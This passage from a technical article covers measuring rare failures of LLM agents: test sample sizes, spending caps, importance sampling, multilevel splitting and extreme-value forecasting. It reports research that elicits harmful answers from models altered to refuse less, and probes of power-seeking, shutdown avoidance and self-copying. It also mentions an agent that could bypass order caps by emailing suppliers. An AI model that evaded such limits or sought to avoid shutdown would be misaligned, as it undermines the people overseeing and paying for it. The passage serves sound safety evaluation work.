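because the agent might fail on every unfamiliar input. With 30,000 clean runs and 1% unfamiliar inputs, this is 1.01%. Another million runs on the old inputs would only reduce it to about 1%.

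Kaur compared two public sets of harmful prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 messages that real users sent to chatbots. Prompts within the test sets were about three times as similar to one another as they were to the users' messages. Kaur points out that these sets imitate attackers, so they could still resemble real attacks even if they are unlike ordinary messages. A purchasing agent mostly handles ordinary requests, so its tests need ordinary inputs, including badly written supplier pages.

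Graders make mistakes too. If an automatic grader detects only 80% of absurd orders, and misses the rest at random, the bound rises from $3/n$ to $3/(0.8n)$, and ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 37,500 clean runs. If the grader checks only whether supplies arrived, it could miss every bulk order, and then no number of clean runs would limit how often bulk orders happen.

Testers can check a grader by planting absurd orders in the transcripts. If the grader catches all 59 planted orders, they can be 95% confident that it catches at least 95% of similar orders. Kaur recommends a similar check on the whole test, using a model known to have the fault. If the test usually finds the fault in that model and rarely reports one in a sound model, even a few clean repetitions are strong evidence.

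### The 1993 argument about safety-critical software

Engineers faced the same problem when computers began to control aircraft and nuclear plants. Two papers from 1993 argued that testing could not show that such software was safe enough.

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a flight computer that must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a 10-hour flight. Such a computer would run for an average of about 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, between failures. Even testing 10,000 copies at once would take an average of 114 years to produce one failure. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why such a low rate is desirable. Even at one failure in a billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of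 at least one failure in 30 years.

Fixing faults as they appear doesn't avoid the need for long testing, because the faults that cause the most frequent failures tend to appear first and the rest are increasingly hard to find. In one military system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, the average time between failures rose less than fourfold, from 289 to 1,054 units, while total testing time rose nearly twelvefold, from 6,380 to 74,364.

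Another idea was to have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions vote. If three versions each fail on one input in a million, and fail independently, a majority fails on about three inputs in a trillion. Butler and Finelli objected that nobody could verify that the versions fail independently without testing for as long as before. They cited Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more simultaneous failures than independence would predict. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder than others, so if one version fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too.

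A second model that reviews the first model's orders has the same weakness as repeated drafts from one model, because one product page may mislead both. If each model misses one absurd order in 1,000, both could miss close to one in 1,000, rather than the one in a million expected if their errors were independent.

The 1993 argument is weaker for purchasing agents for two reasons. First, a company can probably tolerate far more than one bad order in a billion. Second, Butler and Finelli make an exception for slow systems that testers can run quickly. If a system receives one input a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, the million-year wait falls to 1.3 years. An agent that makes 30 decisions a day is also slow, and a developer can run thousands of simulations at once. The limits are then the cost of the runs and the realism of the simulation. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) wrote in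 *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that their earlier argument was never meant to set a fixed numerical limit. They said that faster computers had made much longer tests feasible, but that this made it more important to ask whether the simulation and the grading were correct.

### Evidence from before the test

A developer may also have evidence about an agent from outside the test, such as experience with similar agents it has released or knowledge that the design is simple and cautious. Bayesian statistics combines this prior evidence with the test results.

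Littlewood and Strigini first consider an observer with no prior knowledge. After a period $t_0$ without failures, this observer's probability of getting through a further period $t$ is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

so there is a 50:50 chance that the system will run without failure for as long again. After 30,000 clean decisions, one agent would have a 73% chance of a year without failures, but 1,000 agents together would have only a 0.3% chance.

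A good record with earlier products gives only limited assurance about the next one. If a company's method has produced $n$ products, all safe, an observer who began with no opinion should give the next one a probability of $(n+1)/(n+2)$ of being safe. After ten successes that is 92%, far below the confidence needed to establish a very low failure rate. A new model may also be too different from the earlier ones for their record to count.

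People rarely know enough to write down a complete set of prior probabilities. Conservative Bayesian inference, which Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, review and extend, needs only a partial belief, such as 90% confidence that the failure rate is at most 1 in 100,000. The method considers every prior consistent with that belief and uses the most pessimistic. Let $\theta$ be the confidence that the rate is at most $\epsilon$, and let $b$ be the rate the developer wants to exclude. The worst case puts probability $\theta$ at exactly $\epsilon$ and the rest just above $b$, so after $n$ clean runs

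$$P(\text{rate} \le b) \ge \frac{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-b)^n}$$

With $\epsilon$ at 1 in 100,000 and $b$ at 1 in 10,000, a developer who starts with 90% confidence needs about 8,300 clean runs to reach 95%. One who starts with 50% needs about 32,700, slightly more than the rule of three requires. Prior evidence therefore saves a lot of testing only if it is strong, and the developer must be able to justify it.

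Salako and Zhao also show that if the runs may be dependent and the initial confidence is too low, a long clean test can eventually make an assessor less confident. In some cases, a few isolated failures would be more reassuring than none. This is because a system that rarely starts failing but then fails many times in a row could produce a very long clean record despite a high average failure rate, so the record can start to look like a quiet period between bursts of failures.

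Developers can also gather evidence by releasing an agent in stages. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) reviews work on self-driving cars that links the size of each stage to the record of safe operation so far. Ten purchasing agents that each make 30 decisions a day would make 30,000 real decisions in 100 days. Staged release solves the problem of unrealistic inputs, but the early customers bear the risk. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) also warns that the evidence must come from the same version of the software, and the Stockholm café's agent had changed models in less than 100 days.

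### Hard limits on what an agent can do

Littlewood and Strigini also suggest designing the surrounding system so that nobody has to rely on almost perfect software. British nuclear guidelines at the time did not allow engineers to assume that safety software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. If a plant needed to be safer than that, it needed separate safety mechanisms.

For a purchasing agent, the simplest such mechanism is a cap on order size. If the ordering software rejects any order for more than 500 gloves, the agent can't buy 3,000 in one order, however likely it is to try, so the developer can limit the loss without estimating that likelihood.

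The cap must be in the ordering software or at the bank, since an instruction in the prompt only changes the probabilities. In their 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini distinguish evidence that a program rarely fails from evidence that it has no faults. A cap can be a few lines of ordinary code, which a programmer can check completely. A language model can't be faultless in this sense under plain sampling, because the softmax gives every token some chance of being drawn.

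A cap on each order can still allow large losses over time. With a limit of $100 per order and 30 orders a day, an agent could waste $3,000 a day, or about $1.1 million a year. A total budget of $500 a day would reduce this to $182,500 a year. These worst-case figures hold whatever the failure rate is, as long as the caps work. If tests have also shown that at most one order in 10,000 is bad, the expected loss under the $100 limit is no more than about $110 a year, but this estimate also depends on all the assumptions about independent runs, realistic inputs and accurate graders.

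Caps also block some orders that the business needs. A café preparing for a large event may need 600 gloves, and someone then has to approve the order. If the limit is so low that people approve dozens of orders a day, they will probably stop reading them carefully.

Several kinds of failure can get past a cap:

- The agent can split a large order into small ones, so the limit must also apply to totals over a week or a month.
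- The units can be wrong. A limit of 500 does little if the supplier sells gloves in cases of 1,000 and the software counts cases.
- An agent that can send email may order directly from a supplier, as the café's agent could, and bypass the ordering software.
- Many agents can make the same mistake at once. If 5,000 branches each have a $500 daily budget, a misleading page on a shared supplier's website could cost $2.5 million in a day.

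Harm that doesn't involve spending needs other limits. Read-only access and backups that the agent can't reach would protect a database. False statements to customers are harder to block, because no simple rule separates them from true ones. And a cap can't stop an agent from missing an order, as the café's agent did with bread.

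## Sampling methods that make rare failures common enough to measure

Measuring a failure rate takes far more runs than ruling one out. About 30,000 clean runs exclude rates above 1 in 10,000, but to estimate such a rate, a developer has to see the failure many times. With $n$ independent runs and a failure probability $p$, the relative standard error of the estimate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{np}}$$

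The developer needs about a million runs, of which about 100 fail, to estimate $p$ with a relative standard error of 10% when $p$ is 1 in 10,000. Andon Labs' figure for a simulated year with GPT-6 Sol is $104, so a million such runs would cost $104 million. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) gives a requirement of about 100 billion runs for an event with a one-in-a-billion chance.

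Physicists and engineers have two ways to estimate the rate of a rare failure without so many runs. Importance sampling alters the system so that it fails often, then corrects the estimate for the alteration. Multilevel splitting restarts the unaltered system from situations already partway to the failure.

### How importance sampling works

Let $p(\tau)$ be the probability that an agent produces the trajectory $\tau$, and let $F(\tau)$ be 1 if the trajectory contains the failure and 0 if it doesn't. Now take a second distribution $q$ over the same trajectories, called the proposal, and multiply and divide by it:

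$$\mu = \sum_\tau p(\tau)F(\tau) = \sum_\tau q(\tau)\,\frac{p(\tau)}{q(\tau)}\,F(\tau)$$

The last expression is an average over runs drawn from $q$. A tester can therefore run an altered agent $n$ times, give each failing run the weight $w = p(\tau)/q(\tau)$, add up the weights and divide by $n$. The estimate is correct on average, provided the altered agent can produce every failure the original can.

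In the printer example, the agent writes "200" with a probability of 0.09%. Suppose an altered copy writes it half the time. Each "200" from the copy has a weight of 0.0009/0.5 = 0.0018. If 50 of 100 runs produce it, the estimate is 50 × 0.0018/100 = 0.09%. The standard error after 100 runs is about 10% of the estimate, and plain counting would need about 111,000 runs to match that.

The number of runs saved depends on how well the proposal covers the different routes to the failure. The printer agent can also reach "200" by misreading a product page. This second route has a probability of 0.09%, the same as the first, so the true total is 0.18%. The table compares three ways of estimating that total.

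| Agent that the tester runs | Runs that fail | Runs needed for a 10% error |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.18% | 55,000 |
| Altered to write "200" half the time after a normal history | 50% | 28,000 |
| Altered so that each route occurs in 25% of runs | 50% | 100 |

Both altered agents fail half the time, but one of them barely improves on plain counting because it misreads the page as rarely as the original does. About 91% of the time, 100 runs of this agent would include no order that followed a misreading, and the estimate would be about 0.09%, half the true value. In the remaining cases, one such run with a weight of 1 would raise the estimate to about 1.1%, six times the true value. The estimate is still correct on average, but a tester who does this only once will probably get one that is too low. They would see no sign of the problem in the data, since about 50 failures would have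 identical weights.

Yang and colleagues separate these two effects in a formula for the variance:

$$\text{Var}(\hat\mu) = \frac{\mu^2}{n}\left[\frac{1-r}{r} + \frac{\chi^2}{r}\right]$$

Here $r$ is the share of the altered agent's runs that fail, and $\chi^2$ measures how much its mix of failures differs from the original's. A good proposal fails often, with nearly the same mix of failures as the original. The ideal proposal would make every failing trajectory more likely by the same factor, $1/\mu$, and every other trajectory impossible. The estimate would then have zero variance, but building this proposal requires knowing $\mu$, which is what the tester is trying to estimate.

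One partial safeguard is to include some runs of the original agent, as *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) does with test questions. If a share $\lambda$ of the runs come from the original and the tester computes the weights against the mixture, then

$$w = \frac{p}{\lambda p + (1-\lambda)q} \le \frac{1}{\lambda}$$

With $\lambda$ at 10%, no weight can exceed 10, so even a very poor proposal needs at most about ten times as many runs as plain counting. The mixture limits the damage when the proposal misses a route to failure, but it doesn't identify which route was missed.

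### Harmful answers from altered models

Wu and Hilton brought importance sampling to this problem in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024). As Yang and colleagues describe it, Wu and Hilton used a deterministic model with random inputs and estimated how often an input would make one particular token the model's top choice. For importance sampling, they drew inputs from an altered distribution. This did best among the methods they compared.

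Angell and colleagues instead keep the input fixed and estimate how often the model's random sampling produces a harmful answer. Counting harmful answers directly required 3.13 million answers per model, 10,000 for each harmful request. All five models showed a gap like Llama-3.1-8B's between the results for one answer and for 10,000, but the size of the gap varied widely.

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer: one greedy answer | At least one in 10,000 samples |
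|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

With this many samples, even a very good automatic judge could distort the result. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63% of requests would appear to have a harmful answer even if the model never gave one. Olmo-3-7B's 17.9% suggests that the judge is much more accurate than this, because even if all the flagged answers were false alarms, the false-alarm rate would be only about 1 in 50,000. At that rate, false alarms could explain at most about 18 percentage points of Llama-3.1-8B's 74%, assuming the judge is equally accurate on both models.

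Angell and colleagues avoid drawing millions of samples by taking answers from an altered copy of the model that refuses less often, then weighting each answer to correct for the difference between the two models. They keep the sampling close to the original model by mixing the two models' token probabilities and by switching to the original after the first few tokens. Tokens after the switch are drawn with the original model's probabilities, so they don't affect the weight.

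The method's estimates matched those from plain counting with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. For example, 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000, whereas 500 ordinary samples would have a 95% chance of containing no harmful answer. The method also worked for flattery and invented facts in answers to harmless questions, and it saved the most samples when the fault was rare.

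The plain counts can confirm estimates only down to about 1 in 10,000, and even there they are imprecise. A request with ten harmful answers in 10,000 samples has a 95% interval from 0.05% to 0.18%, and the comparison left out requests with no harmful answers. The estimate of 1.3 in ten million for the xenophobia request therefore could not be checked directly. The high estimates for some rewordings have better support, because ordinary sampling from the riskiest ones quickly produced harmful answers.

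### Much rarer events

Yang and colleagues tested importance sampling on events as rare as one in a billion. They used the appearance of a chosen word in a text of 10 to 50 tokens because they could calculate its probability accurately. At every position, the model gives the probability that the word comes next. Summing these probabilities up to the word's first appearance in each ordinary run, then averaging the sums across runs, gives an accurate estimate even if the word never appears.

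In one experiment, researchers trained an altered copy of GPT-2 Small, an early and very small model, to produce each of ten rare words more often. In the original model, each word had between a 1 in 100 million and a 1 in 10 million chance of appearing in a 50-token text. Using the altered copy, it took about 1,100 samples to estimate these probabilities to within a factor of ten 95% of the time, compared with about 92 million for plain counting. Even with training included, the method used less than 1/800 of the compute.

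The advantage shrank when the event could happen in more ways. When three words all had to appear, in any order, the method reduced the number of samples by a factor of at most 196 and the computing by a factor of at most 11. For the most common combinations, training the copy took far more computing than simply counting.

A developer who can see token probabilities could apply Yang and colleagues' checking method directly to an agent by recording the probability of "200" whenever the agent writes a quantity and averaging it over runs. A misreading would still take about 1,000 runs to appear, and the method works only if the tester can name the tokens that make up the failure.

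In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) reach rare texts by repeated editing. They cut a finished text at a random point, have the model write a new ending, and accept or reject the new version by a rule that favours the rare property. They correct for this bias afterwards. The basic version of the method needs only the model's text, not its token probabilities.

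*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* studies very hard-to-read text as a rare output of a tiny model trained on children's stories. According to the conference's lay summary, 8 million generations were enough to study texts that should occur once in a hundred trillion. Many of the extreme ones were nonsense, such as a story about a character named Trurururu in which the syllable "ru" repeats dozens of times.

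A probability of one in a hundred trillion is too small to check by counting ordinary samples. When Dorman and colleagues doubled the number of editing steps, some of their rarest estimates changed by nearly 100%, so they describe these as probably the right order of magnitude. Yang and colleagues tested the method on words with known probabilities. It was accurate for moderately rare words but never produced a word rarer than about 1 in 100,000. Small edits can change a text's readability gradually, whereas a given word is either in the text or not.

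Pernice and Aranguri report needing up to 30 times fewer runs than plain counting, with a method that extrapolates instead of weighting. They blend the token scores of Qwen 3 4B with those of a variant that rarely refuses. With a share $\alpha$ of the original model in the blend, the logarithm of the rate of harmful answers falls roughly in a straight line as $\alpha$ rises:

$$\log_{10} P(\alpha) \approx a - b\alpha$$

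Researchers measure the rate of harmful answers at values of $\alpha$ where such answers are common, fit a line to the logarithm of the rate, and extend it to $\alpha = 1$, the unaltered model. If the rate is 10% at $\alpha = 0.5$ and 1% at $\alpha = 0.7$, the line predicts about 0.03% at $\alpha = 1$.

The factor of 30 applies to an easier task than estimating the rate. Pernice and Aranguri took prompts with no harmful answer in 100 runs and tested how well each method could separate those with at least one harmful answer in 100,000 runs from those with none. A method can rank prompts well even if all its estimates are ten times too high. Their method also beat importance sampling, but the version of importance sampling they tested sampled whole answers from the variant, without the mixing and early switch that Angell and colleagues use to keep the weights stable. Unlike importance sampling,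 extrapolation is not guaranteed to be right on average, and if the line bends near the original model, more runs won't correct the error.

### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting replaces one rare event with a series of more common ones. Suppose an office wants 2 printers, and 10% of runs lead to an order for more than 5. Of those runs, 10% go past 20. Of the runs that pass 20, 10% go past 60, and of these, 10% reach 200. Then

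$$P(\ge 200) = 0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = \frac{1}{10{,}000}$$

The tester starts with 3,600 ordinary runs. About 360 pass 5 printers, and the tester saves each one's state at that point. The next 3,600 runs start from these saved states, so all have already passed 5 printers, and about 360 go on to pass 20. After four batches, the tester multiplies together the share of runs that passed the threshold in each batch to get the estimate.

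If the samples in each batch are independent, estimating a 10% share from $N$ of them adds $0.9/(0.1N) = 9/N$ to the squared relative error. Four batches add $36/N$, and setting this equal to $0.1^2$ gives $N = 3{,}600$, or 14,400 runs in total, about one-seventieth of the million that plain counting needs. In practice the error is larger, because the 3,600 runs in a later batch share only about 360 beginnings. The levels can also adapt to the samples' scores, as in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), which applies splitting to language models.

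Splitting works well only if runs reach the failure gradually. If the café's agent bought its 6,000 napkins in a dozen orders of 500, a tester could save its state after the second order, the fourth and so on. But an agent that writes "200" instead of "2" goes from no order to a huge one in a single token, leaving no intermediate state to save. Splitting also works poorly when a misreading at ten o'clock leads to a bulk order of printers at noon, because the number of printers ordered stays at zero for two hours even though the failure has become very likely.

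The ideal scale would be the probability that the run will eventually fail, given everything that has happened so far. Yang and colleagues point out that calculating this probability is at least as hard as the original problem, since its value at the start of a run is the failure rate itself. Testers therefore have to use a substitute, and which one they choose matters a great deal.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that keeps a fixed number of partly written answers, each with a weight. The method regularly groups the answers by how likely they seem to lead to the rare event, then copies answers in the small groups and thins out the large ones. Suppose an agent has 100 partial runs, each with a weight of 0.01, and in one of them it has misread a product page. The method could replace that run with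 50 copies weighted 0.0002 each, and cut the other 99 runs to 50 weighted 0.0198 each. Because each group's total weight stays the same and every continuation comes from the original model, the estimate is correct on average however the tester forms the groups.

The estimate can still be very noisy if the groups are poorly chosen. For one story prompt, a small model wrote a toxic ending about once in 80,000 attempts. When Liu and colleagues grouped the partial stories by how toxic they already were, the method needed more than twice as many samples as plain counting. The best results came from grouping partial stories by the model's internal activations early on and by toxicity later, but this only cut the number of samples to about half of what plain counting needed.

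Liu and colleagues also compared their method with Angell and colleagues' on three kinds of harmful request to Llama-3.1-8B, with 1,024 samples per estimate and five repeats. The failures were not very rare, with reference rates of 2.6%, 3.8% and 0.25%. Averaged over the repeats, Angell and colleagues' method missed these rates by 31%, 44% and 129%, while the new method missed them by 14%, 16% and 26%. Plain counting with the same total number of samples would have had standard errors of about 9%, 7% and 28% of the reference rates, so the comparison doesn't show that either method is worth using for failures this common.

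Splitting has an advantage when the definition of failure changes. Liu and colleagues lowered the threshold for a toxic story after collecting the samples. With the old samples, Angell and colleagues' method underestimated the new rate by 58%, because its altered model had concentrated on the most toxic stories. Three of the four versions of the splitting method were within about 2%. A developer who builds an altered agent to study bulk orders would have a similar problem if they later decided to count duplicate orders too.

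### RARETRAP and over-long answers

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) apply splitting to the prompts instead of the answers. Their method, RARETRAP, needs only the text that a model returns, so it works on commercial models. They mainly studied answers of at least 20,000 tokens, which waste money and computing time.

A probability over prompts requires a distribution of prompts, so Eshra and colleagues construct an artificial one. They draw 200 random numbers from a normal distribution and use a fixed formula to convert them into 40 positions in the space where a small "surrogate" model represents its tokens. The token nearest to each position becomes part of the prompt. A person would be unlikely to type the resulting string of 40 tokens as a request.

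RARETRAP first tries 200 such prompts. If at least 20 produce an over-long answer, it reports that share and stops. Otherwise it extends the set to 1,000 prompts and keeps the 100 with the longest answers. It then makes small random changes to the numbers behind these prompts, rejecting any change that makes the answer shorter than the cutoff for those 100. This gives 900 new samples, and the process repeats with a higher cutoff until enough answers reach 20,000 tokens. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the cutoffs were 878, 1,719, 8,118 and finally 20,000 tokens.

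The table shows some of the estimates with Qwen3-0.6B as the surrogate.

| Model | Estimated chance of an over-long answer | Prompts tried |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | 100% | 200 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 7.2% | 1,900 |
| GPT-5.4, extra-high reasoning effort | 1.3% | 1,900 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.39% | 2,800 |
| Nemotron-3.5-Lightning | 0.13% | 2,800 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high reasoning effort | 0.034% | 3,700 |

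At a rate of 0.034%, 3,700 ordinary prompts would produce only about one over-long answer, far too few for a useful estimate. The saved examples also show that in nearly all of GPT-5.4's over-long answers, hidden reasoning used up the whole allowance and the user would have received no text. Some other models wrote that they were stuck or repeating themselves, but carried on.

Eshra and colleagues warn that the figures are "not [...] estimates of deployment prevalence". Changing only the surrogate moved the estimate for Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 from 54.5% to 0.93%. Each figure is a failure rate on a different set of strange prompts, so neither is the model's true failure rate. The provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts to Claude Sonnet 4.6, far more than it would block from ordinary customers. Models tested with the same surrogate receive the same prompts, so the figures are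 more useful for comparing models than for predicting failures in use.

Eshra and colleagues compared five RARETRAP runs with plain counting in four cases, and the averages agreed. They make no claim about accuracy at much lower probabilities. Applying the method to a purchasing agent would require a realistic distribution of inputs, such as one built from replayed conversations, and a way to make small changes to a supplier's page or a customer's email while keeping it realistic.

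### What changes when the model is an agent

One part of importance sampling carries over to agents easily. The environment terms in a trajectory's probability are the same for the original agent and the altered one, so they cancel in the weight:

$$w(\tau) = \prod_{r=1}^{R} \frac{P_{\text{model}}(Y_r \mid h_r)}{P_{\text{altered}}(Y_r \mid h_r)}$$

A tester therefore doesn't need to know how likely a supplier was to send a certain reply. Angell and colleagues give the equivalent formula for conversations with a simulated user. An agent altered to over-order still needs a test environment, because it shouldn't have access to a real company credit card.

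The cancellation also means that altering the model does not make rare situations more common. If the failure begins with a confusing page that only one supplier in 1,000 has, the altered agent will meet that page just as rarely. The tester would have to show the page more often and correct for that too, which requires knowing how common such pages are. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) does something similar for robots by choosing risky situations more often and multiplying the weights over the steps of a run.

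Long runs make the weights unstable because each weight is a product of ratios, one for every token the agent writes. If a run has $L$ tokens and the logarithms of their ratios vary independently with standard deviation $s$, the share of runs that effectively count towards the estimate is about $e^{-Ls^2}$.

| Tokens written | Ratios vary by 5% | Ratios vary by 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 88% | 61% |
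| 500 | 29% | 0.7% |
| 2,000 | 0.7% | 0.0000002% |

Importance sampling weights each run by the product of its per-token probability ratios, so its estimates get noisier as runs get longer. If each ratio varied independently with a standard deviation of 10%, half a billion runs of 2,000 tokens would give about as much information as one run sampled directly from the original model. Yang and colleagues had good results with sequences of up to 50 tokens, but an agent can write more than that before its first tool call.

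A tester could alter the model only at a few tokens, such as the quantity in an order, so that the weight has only a few factors however long the run is. But this proposal did badly in the printer example because it makes the unlucky draw common and leaves the misreading rare. To make both common, the tester would also have to alter how the agent reads the page, which would require suspecting in advance that misreading is a problem.

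Access also limits who can use importance sampling. Computing an importance weight requires the probability of every token under both models, including tokens in the agent's reasoning. Claude Opus 5 doesn't return its full reasoning, so customers can't compute these weights for it. Angell and colleagues' way of altering a model also requires access to its parameters. The company that makes a model has this access, but other developers can use importance sampling only on open models.

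Splitting avoids the weights and the hidden probabilities, but the tester has to save an agent partway through a run and restart it from that point many times. Saving the conversation is easy, but the environment must also return to the same state, including files, stock, bank balance and sent emails. A tester can restore a simulated shop, but can't undo an email to a real supplier.

Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, show that restarting is practical for coding agents. They used 150 problems from SWE-bench Verified and two open models. For 107 failed runs, they reconstructed the state at intermediate steps, restarted the agent from each one, and estimated its chance of success. That estimate is close to the ideal scale for splitting, although these failures were common enough to study without splitting.

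Their results also suggest that a tester can't easily choose the levels by reading transcripts. They asked four leading models to mark the step where each run went wrong. At 66% of the marked steps, the agent's chance of success had not dropped. A tester who based the levels on such judgements might save many runs that are no closer to failure than the rest.

No study found by December 2026 uses importance sampling or splitting to estimate the probability of a rare failure in a multi-step LLM agent. Yang and colleagues cite agents as motivation but test short texts, and Angell and colleagues leave agents to future work. Pernice and Aranguri suggest that their extrapolation could work on whole conversations but test only single answers.

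A rough first estimate might not be very expensive, because a developer may only need to know whether a rate is closer to 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000. If a relative error of 50% is acceptable, the printer example needs 144 runs per level, or 576 in total, compared with 40,000 for plain counting. At $104 a run, that is about $60,000 instead of $4.2 million, and restarted runs would cost less because they begin partway through. But each new batch would start from only about 14 saved states, so the runs would be far from independent. The developer would have to repeat the procedure several times to find out how much the estimate varies.

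## Extrapolating from observed failures to the scale of deployment

A developer also needs to know how the risk grows when an agent goes from a thousand test tasks to a million real ones. The simplest forecast multiplies the failure rate in testing by the number of queries in use. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) uses this method with 9,000 answers per model, sampled from 90 prompts. Three failures in 9,000 answers would mean about 333 in a million. But if the test shows no failures, the forecast is zero for any number of queries.

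Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to do better by measuring each test query's elicitation probability, the chance that one answer to it shows the behaviour of interest. The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, track how the largest of these probabilities grows with the number of queries, then extend the trend to many more queries than they tested. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* compares this to measuring a lake's temperature at several shallow depths and using the pattern to predict the temperature further down.

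### What happens to the largest of many draws

The trend comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. The central limit theorem describes the average of many independent draws, and the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem is its counterpart for the largest draw, as the introductory article *Forecasting extreme outcomes* explains. Take the largest of $n$ independent draws from one distribution. If shifting and rescaling this maximum makes its distribution settle into a fixed shape as $n$ grows, then, apart from its position and scale, that shape must be

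$$G(x) = \exp\left(-(1+\xi x)^{-1/\xi}\right)$$

The number $\xi$ depends on the tail of the original distribution. Light tails, such as that of people's heights, have $\xi = 0$, and the formula becomes $\exp(-e^{-x})$, the Gumbel distribution. Heavy tails, such as that of people's wealth, have $\xi > 0$. The tallest of a million people is only a little taller than the tallest of a thousand, but the richest of a million is probably many times richer than the richest of a thousand. If $\xi$ is negative, the values have an upper limit, which the maximum approaches as the sample grows.

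The theorem requires independent draws from the same distribution, and even then the distribution of the maximum may not settle into a fixed shape. For some counts, such as those that follow a Poisson distribution, it never does.

A related method uses all the draws above a high threshold, not just the largest. Padoan and Rizzelli use it in *Statistical Prediction of Peaks Over a Threshold* (2025) to predict events more severe than any on record. If $\xi = 0$, the amounts by which draws exceed the threshold roughly follow an exponential distribution. The logarithm of the share of draws above a given level then falls linearly as the level rises, and Jones and colleagues' forecasts depend on this relationship.

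### From ten probabilities to a forecast

A probability can't exceed 1, so Jones and colleagues first convert each elicitation probability $p$ into a score that has no ceiling:

$$\psi = -\log(-\log p)$$

With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.1% has a score of −1.93, 1% has −1.53 and 50% has 0.37. Let $S(\psi)$ be the share of queries that score above $\psi$. For high scores, the method assumes that

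$$\log S(\psi) \approx a\psi + b$$

It finds $a$ and $b$ by least squares from the ten highest scores among $m$ test queries, taking $i/m$ as the share for the $i$-th highest. The score that one query in $n$ exceeds, and the matching probability, are then

$$Q_\psi(n) = -\frac{\log n + b}{a}, \qquad Q_p(n) = e^{-e^{-Q_\psi(n)}}$$

The paper prints $b$ with the wrong sign in this formula. It justifies expecting a Gumbel tail only by analogy: trying more queries is a little like training a model for longer, and training loss falls predictably with more computation. The case for the method therefore depends on its experiments.

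Suppose a tester runs the printer agent on 1,000 supplier pages and estimates, for each page, the chance that it orders 200 printers instead of 2. The chance is 1% on the worst page and 0.1% on the tenth worst. To keep the arithmetic short, we can draw the line through these two points instead of fitting it to all ten:

$$a = \frac{\log\frac{1}{1000} - \log\frac{10}{1000}}{-1.527 - (-1.933)} \approx -5.68, \qquad b \approx -15.58$$

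For 100,000 pages, $\log n$ is 11.51, so the forecast score is −0.716 and the forecast probability is $e^{-e^{0.716}}$, or about 13%.

| Pages | Chance of a bad order on the worst page |
|---|---|
| 1,000 (tested) | 1% |
| 10,000 | 4.6% |
| 100,000 | 13% |
| 1,000,000 | 26% |

Each tenfold increase in pages multiplies the logarithm of the probability by two thirds. The forecasts are typical values, not upper limits, because the worst of $n$ pages exceeds $Q_p(n)$ about 63% of the time. They are also sensitive to the data. The forecast for 100,000 pages would be 29% if the worst page in the test had a 2% chance, and 4% if it had a 0.5% chance. Fitting all ten points reduces this sensitivity but doesn't remove it.

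The same line can also forecast how many queries are above a chosen danger level. In this example, about one page in 47 million would cause a bad order more than half the time. A developer may care more about the chance of at least one failure when the agent handles each query once:

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

Jones and colleagues estimate the chance of at least one failure by simulating deployments. They take the failure probabilities of common queries from the test results and those of rare queries from the fitted line. The chance of at least one failure can be high even if each query is unlikely to cause one, because small chances add up over many queries.

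### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues first tested whether they could forecast dangerous answers to ten questions about chemicals and nine about biological agents. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 queries for each question. The team tested these queries on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models. In most experiments, the elicitation probability was the chance that the model would output one particular harmful sentence or keyword, which takes little compute to calculate from token probabilities.

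The researchers also studied misaligned actions by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet two-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. One question was whether it would rather analyse a government agency's existing policies or create new ones. Here the query that varied was the system prompt (the developer's opening instructions), and the researchers generated about 100,000 of these for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine.

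The forecasts used 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. Forecasts of the chance of at least one harmful answer covered up to 500,000 queries. The baseline, called the log-normal method, was a normal distribution fitted to all the test scores. The table gives the average errors as factors, so 10 means a typical forecast was ten times too high or too low.

| Forecast | Fitted tail | Log-normal |
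|---|---|---|
| Dangerous answers: probability for the worst query | 47 | 235 |
| Dangerous answers: share of queries above a danger level | 6 | 4,500 |
| Dangerous answers: chance of at least one | 19 | 333 |
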